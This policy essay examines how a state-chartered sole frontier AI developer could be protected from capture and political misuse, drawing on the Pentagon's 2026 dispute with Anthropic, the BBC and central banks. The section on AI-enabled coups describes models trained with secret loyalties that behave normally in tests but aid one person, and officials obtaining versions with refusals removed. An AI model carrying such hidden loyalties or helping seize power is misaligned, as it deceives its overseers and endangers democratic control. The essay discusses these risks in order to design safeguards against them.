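Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government. This would make the government less dependent on the developer for information, but the developer can hire the experts away once they become skilled. Permanently banning them from joining the developer would deter recruits, since no other private employer would do frontier work. A ban of a year or two, with full pay throughout, would be easier to accept and would make a job at the developer less valuable as a reward for favorable treatment.

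Several evaluators are harder for the company to win over than one. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties are more likely to avoid capture than a single public one, though it does not model capture or claim to have solved it. But a sole developer would be the only customer for frontier testing, and having several evaluators will help little if they all depend on that customer.

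Who pays the auditors is probably more important. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. A state could instead charge its developer a levy and assign the auditors itself, but rechecking their work would be harder than in Gujarat, because AI safety has no measure as settled as soot from a chimney.

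The US Constitution makes political spending hard to limit. Since *Citizens United* (2010), companies have been free to spend unlimited amounts on their own election advertising. Federal law bars government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns, but their executives can still give their own money, as Brockman did. The government also generally cannot require a company to give up free speech in return for a benefit, so a license that banned lobbying would probably be challenged in court. Officials did not face this problem after the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, when a new regulator ordered both to stop lobbying immediately.

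### Yardstick competition

A regulator can also learn about one company by looking at another. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed that a regulator set each local monopoly's price at the average cost of similar companies elsewhere. With *N* companies, company *i* receives

price for *i* = (sum of the other companies' costs) / (*N* − 1)

Take the three developers from the auction example, whose costs per thousand queries are $10, $11 and $13.

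| Developer's cost | Price it may charge | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $12.00 | +$2.00 |
| $11.00 | $11.50 | +$0.50 |
| $13.00 | $10.50 | −$2.50 |

A developer's own costs do not affect its price. If the developer with the highest cost cuts it by $2, to $11, it still charges $10.50 and keeps the whole saving. If it exaggerates its costs, it only raises its rivals' prices. The regulator therefore does not need to know what a model ought to cost. But the developers must be similar, or differ in ways the regulator can adjust for, and they must not collude. With two developers, each one's price is the other's cost, so both would profit if they agreed to report high costs.

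The same comparison could help with safety. If one developer claimed that thoroughly testing a new model took six months, and another did it in two and found more flaws, the regulator would know to question the first developer's claim. But industry averages are a poor guide when the whole industry is careless, and the similar failures at three companies in July 2026 suggest that it sometimes is.

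With one developer, the regulator has no other firms' costs to average. It could use the company's own past costs, but if the developer cut its cost from $10 to $8, the regulator would lower its price to $8 at the next review, so the developer would have less reason to cut costs. British law treats the loss of a comparison as a harm in itself. The water regulator for England and Wales compares regional monopolies with one another, and competition officials must consider whether a large merger between them would make those comparisons harder.

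The state could partly check the developer's costs against those of foreign developers, though they may have cheaper electricity, different safety rules and strong reasons to keep their costs secret. It could also run a small laboratory that trains models well below the frontier. The laboratory's staff would know what chips, engineers and safety tests cost at perhaps a hundredth of the developer's scale, and could challenge the developer's figures for older and smaller models. They would be less help with the developer's newest model, which is the one officials most need a second opinion on.

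## State misuse of the developer and the conditions for independence

Most protections against capture give officials more staff, money and information. These resources also make it easier for officeholders to direct the developer toward their own ends.

### How officeholders could use each tie

If a president wanted the country's only AI developer to make its model friendlier to his party before an election, any of the state's ties to the company could help him.

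| Tie | How an officeholder could misuse it | What would expose or limit the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| License | Withhold approval of a new model until the company changes its answers | A deadline for decisions, with written reasons |
| Board seats | Replace directors who object | Removal only for listed causes that a court can check |
| Entrenched terms | Waive the duties of a cooperative company and enforce them strictly on a defiant one | Publication of every waiver |
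| Public money | Delay a payment or threaten the next contract | Funding fixed for several years |

A developer that needs the state's approval to release a model may change the model's answers to suit officials before they ask. If a new model would earn $24 billion a year, each month of waiting for approval costs the developer $2 billion, and the regulator can always claim to need more time for tests.

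A demand for secret access would be harder to detect. An intelligence agency could ask for a version of the model with its refusals removed, classify the arrangement, and forbid the few employees who know about it from discussing it. Most legislators and any directors without security clearances would not find out.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of where such access could lead. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Even dictators now need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can stall or leak. A leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their cooperation.

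Davidson and colleagues identify three risks. A head of state could insist that the AI systems doing the government's work obey him personally. Someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but helps him when it has the chance. And a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power before anyone else understood what the systems could do.

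They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Such a coup need not involve military force. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, also discusses elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances while in office.

Under the proposed safeguards, developers would adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments would write these requirements into law and their purchasing contracts, forbid the use of government AI for partisan ends and keep any one person from directing too many military systems. A contract could, for example, entitle the developer to refuse any order to train a model that obeys a named individual, and give a legislative committee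 the same access to the model as the president's staff.

Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 percent chance of having a secret loyalty, independently of the others. If an army runs on one model, there is a 5 percent chance that all its systems have a secret loyalty. If the army divides its systems among three suppliers, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). The chance that at least one of the three models has a secret loyalty rises to about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³), but the remaining systems could still resist.

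A state with a sole developer cannot use this safeguard. The report recommends avoiding a single centralized project unless other risks make it necessary. Its argument is based on reasoning about future systems, because nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind. But in 2026, a government and a developer fought over contract terms much like those the report proposes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

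American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used its model.

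In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on weapons that kill without a person making the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was too unreliable for such weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

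On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it, even business unrelated to defense. Formal designations under two laws followed on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the assessment of its risk, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

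The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, as saying operational control belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company." Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version.

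Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas." Anthropic argued in court that officials had punished it for stating its position publicly.

Two courts reached different results, partly because they applied different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law she applied concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and had denied it a hearing. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

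The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25. The law behind it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The two judges in the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deceptive or subversive acts because the words around it describe sabotage and malice.

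The majority also found that the Pentagon acted over the contract, not over speech, reasoning that it had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. Judge Lin relied on officials' words, including a memo by Michael that listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both motives may have been present. If Anthropic had kept quiet, there would still have been a contract dispute, but perhaps not a ban announced on social media.

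On November 18 the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018. No decision on the request was public by early December.

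The label therefore stands. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a November 20 CNBC interview in which Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities." CNBC also reported that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after talks with Anthropic collapsed.

### Could a sole developer refuse?

Anthropic could refuse because it had investors and other customers, and because a court acted quickly. Judge Lin issued her first order 17 days after the company sued. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. Refusing was still risky, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the ban.

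Because the Pentagon had other suppliers, Anthropic could refuse to take part in an activity but could not prevent it. A sole developer's refusal might prevent it, so officials would have a much stronger reason to overcome that refusal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon gets 100 units of value a month from a developer's frontier model and would get 90 from a rival's. If the Pentagon drops the developer, the Pentagon loses 10 units a month and the developer loses the 5 percent of its revenue that comes from the Pentagon. If there is no rival, the Pentagon loses all 100 units, but the developer still loses only 5 percent. Dropping the developer is then a poor threat, so the developer can bargain harder.

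Officials would also hesitate to suspend the license of a developer they depend on. They would probably prefer methods that keep the model running, such as replacing the board or issuing an order under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth's second threat would become the more natural one. A sole developer could negotiate its price and terms more easily, but it would find it harder to decline the work.

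Courts might also be less willing to help a sole developer. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a contained financial loss to one company against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes this reasoning. The same comparison would favor the government even more if the company were the military's only source of frontier AI.

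National Law Review points out that the majority's reading in the September ruling could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who does not pay. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so officials could use any of those refusals to justify a designation.

### The BBC

The BBC has had ties to the state for nearly a century. Its current royal charter, which runs from 2017 to the end of 2027, sets out its mission and requires it to be independent, particularly in editorial decisions. Ministers can renew the charter without legislation.

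The government chooses the BBC's chair and four of the other thirteen board members. The board chooses the rest, so government appointees are a minority, but this did not keep politics out of the appointments. Richard Sharp, who became chair in 2021, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his involvement in a loan of up to £800,000 for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who chose him.

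Most of the BBC's money comes from a license fee, which households pay to watch live television or the BBC's streaming service. Ministers set the fee for at least five years at a time, which should protect the BBC from yearly threats to its funding. In 2022 they froze it at £159 for two years and promised increases in line with inflation after that. When the first increase was due, they switched to a lower measure of inflation and allowed 6.7 percent instead of the roughly 9 percent the BBC expected. This cost the BBC about £90 million a year. A long settlement therefore needs an exact formula for increases as well as a fixed term.

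Ministers can also order the BBC to withhold material. From 1988 to 1994, the government barred British broadcasters from carrying the voices of Sinn Féin representatives and members of several other Northern Irish groups. The BBC had actors read their words and told viewers why. The public knew about the order and could debate it, which would not be possible with a secret order to change an AI model's answers.

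The UK government opened its review of the BBC's current charter in December 2025 with a consultation on funding, governance and independence. Because the charter expires, the BBC has to report on ministers while it negotiates with them over its own future. A charter that continued until Parliament changed it would reduce the pressure this puts on the BBC.

The BBC often embarrasses governments, so its protections probably have some effect. But nobody can count the stories its editors avoided, or compare it with an otherwise identical broadcaster without a charter.

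### Central banks

Better measurements are available for central banks. A government facing an election may want low interest rates even if they cause inflation later, so many countries let a central bank set rates without instructions from ministers.

In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared the economic records of 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear loss of growth or employment. Prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, but by more than 7 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent.

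A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on matters such as the governor's term, the bank's objectives and limits on lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed predicted inflation better. A long legal term does little to protect a bank's independence if governors are often removed before it ends.

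Central bank independence is correlated with low inflation but may not cause it. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for other factors, such as openness to trade and past inflation. High inflation can also cause a governor to lose his job, so a correlation between governor turnover and inflation doesn't show that turnover causes inflation.

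Individual cases make a direct effect of political pressure on inflation more plausible. Turkey's president fired the governor of the central bank in March 2021, two days after the bank sharply raised interest rates. Official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022, although higher world energy prices also contributed. Thomas Drechsel used records of US presidents' meetings with Federal Reserve officials and found that political pressure on the Fed raised prices for years afterward.

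The Federal Reserve's governors have 14-year terms, and the bank does not depend on Congress for funding. In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over claims about her mortgage applications, which she denied. The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Cook* let her keep her post.

Officials who are protected from removal can still be pressured in other ways. In January 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for influencing interest rates. An AI developer's directors might face the same tactic.

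The comparison between a central bank and an AI developer is limited because a central bank has a narrow job. Anyone can check whether inflation is near the bank's target, but no single published number shows whether a developer has followed a mandate to build AI safely and for everyone's benefit.

### Federally funded research centers

The United States has about forty federally funded research and development centers, including Los Alamos National Laboratory and several run by the RAND Corporation. Universities, nonprofits and companies operate them under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency. Of these institutions, they most closely resemble a sole AI developer in one respect, because the government gives them work and information that ordinary contractors do not get.

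American procurement rules allow the centers unusual access to sensitive government data and to other companies' proprietary data. In return, a center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. Agreements last up to five years, and before renewing an agreement the sponsor must review whether the center is still needed.

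A similar rule would suit an AI developer that sees secret military data or competitors' safety reports, but outsiders would need to enforce it. In 2006 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs research centers for the Pentagon, also sat on the board of a subcontractor for the F-22 fighter while the institute was studying how the government should buy the aircraft. He resigned after a watchdog group drew attention to this. The Pentagon's inspector general found that he had broken the institute's conflict rules but had not influenced the study.

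The rules protect a center's judgment from commercial interests much better than from its sponsor. In December 2025 the White House budget director announced a plan to break up one of these centers, the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which he called a major source of "climate alarmism." If a sponsor can dismantle a center whose research it dislikes, a duty to be objective gives little protection. An AI developer that depended on one agency for its funding would be in a similar position.

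### Seven conditions

The cases suggest seven conditions for an independent developer. For each condition, the table gives a test that outsiders could carry out and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Condition | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published mandate | The public can read the developer's purpose and the acts it must refuse, and every change to either | Measured, but only as one part of the central bank scores |
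| Long terms, with removal only for cause | Directors' terms are longer than the president's, and few directors leave early | Measured: frequent changes of governor go with higher inflation |
| Funding set for years ahead | A formula fixes the developer's income for at least five years, and no official can change it alone | Example: the BBC's fee and the Federal Reserve's separate income |
| Separate owner and regulator | Different bodies hold the shares and enforce the license, and no official can direct both | Example: the BBC's own governing body regulated much of its work until 2017, when an outside regulator took over |
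| Court review | A judge can suspend an order within weeks and see the evidence for it | Example: Anthropic's California case |
| Public reporting | The developer publishes every government order, or at least the number of secret ones | Limited measurement: more transparent central banks have had steadier inflation |
| Real ability to refuse | The developer has turned down an official request and kept its license, staff and most of its income | Example: Anthropic |

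All the measurements come from central banks. The legal scores combine several protections, so they cannot show how much each one matters alone. The transparency finding, from a 2014 study by Nergiz Dincer and Barry Eichengreen, is also a correlation. Examples can show that a protection is possible and how it might fail, but not how often it works.

The last condition is unusual because nobody can test it by reading the contract. The contract may include a right to refuse that the company would never dare to use. The best evidence that the company would use it is a past refusal, which a new developer would not have.

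### A sole developer against the list

Suppose Congress charters a company as the only lawful developer of frontier models in the United States. The charter states its mission. The president appoints nine directors to nine-year terms, Congress votes on its funding every year, the Treasury owns a tenth of its shares, and the Pentagon is its largest customer.

This company would meet the first condition if its charter also listed the acts it must refuse. It would partly meet two others, since it could go to court and report its public work. But judges might defer to the government during a war, and the company probably could not report its classified contracts.

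It would fail the other four. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, its directors could not rely on a law protecting them from dismissal. Congress could cut its funding each year. The Treasury and the licensing agency would both answer to the president, so the state's financial interest in the company could influence how the agency regulates it. And the company could not safely refuse a major request, because one government would control its license, its board and much of its income.

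Careful drafting could correct some of these failures. Congress could let shareholders or independent trustees elect most of the directors, and fund the developer through customer payments and a five-year contract. It could put the public's shares in a trust outside the Treasury. Regulation is harder to make independent of the president, because he could probably remove the leaders of any agency that enforced the license.

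The ability to refuse would remain the hardest condition to meet. The state could promise to suspend the license only for listed safety violations, with quick court review, but that would help only if the government obeys courts. Otherwise, the developer would need things the state could not easily take, such as foreign customers and the overseas data centers in Bostrom's plan.

### The danger of an independent developer

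A company with protected directors, a guaranteed income and the most capable AI in the country could become more powerful than the officials who chartered it. Davidson and colleagues include the leaders of AI projects among the most likely coup plotters, so their analysis supports limits on the company as well as on a president.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration's position, objects on democratic grounds to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its AI. He argues that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not Anthropic's chief executive. He accepts that courts should review national security claims, and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he thinks a supplier that keeps such control creates too much uncertainty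 for critical military work.

Central bankers have faced a similar objection. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislatures should give independent bodies only tasks with a clear goal, and should leave major choices about values to elected politicians. This description roughly fits setting interest rates to meet an inflation target, but not deciding what a frontier model may do for every hospital, newspaper and army.

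A legislature could limit the developer's independence to a few purposes. The charter could forbid it from training a model loyal to one person, hiding a model's abilities from legislators, or helping officials spy on their political opponents. Directors would have a duty to refuse such orders and would be protected when they did, and the legislature could change these prohibitions only by public vote. Elected officials would decide most other questions about government use. This would protect the developer when a president's order threatens democratic control, while limiting its power in other cases.

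Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they can be lawful, and reasonable people disagree about them. When Anthropic refused to support them, it decided only what its own model would do, and the Pentagon could buy a model from another developer. If a sole developer refused, its directors would be setting national defense policy. But if it had to obey every lawful order, one official could put an unreliable model in charge of weapons. Congress would have to settle in the charter whether the developer may refuse, and who judges whether the model is reliable enough, before either side could use its position to force an answer.
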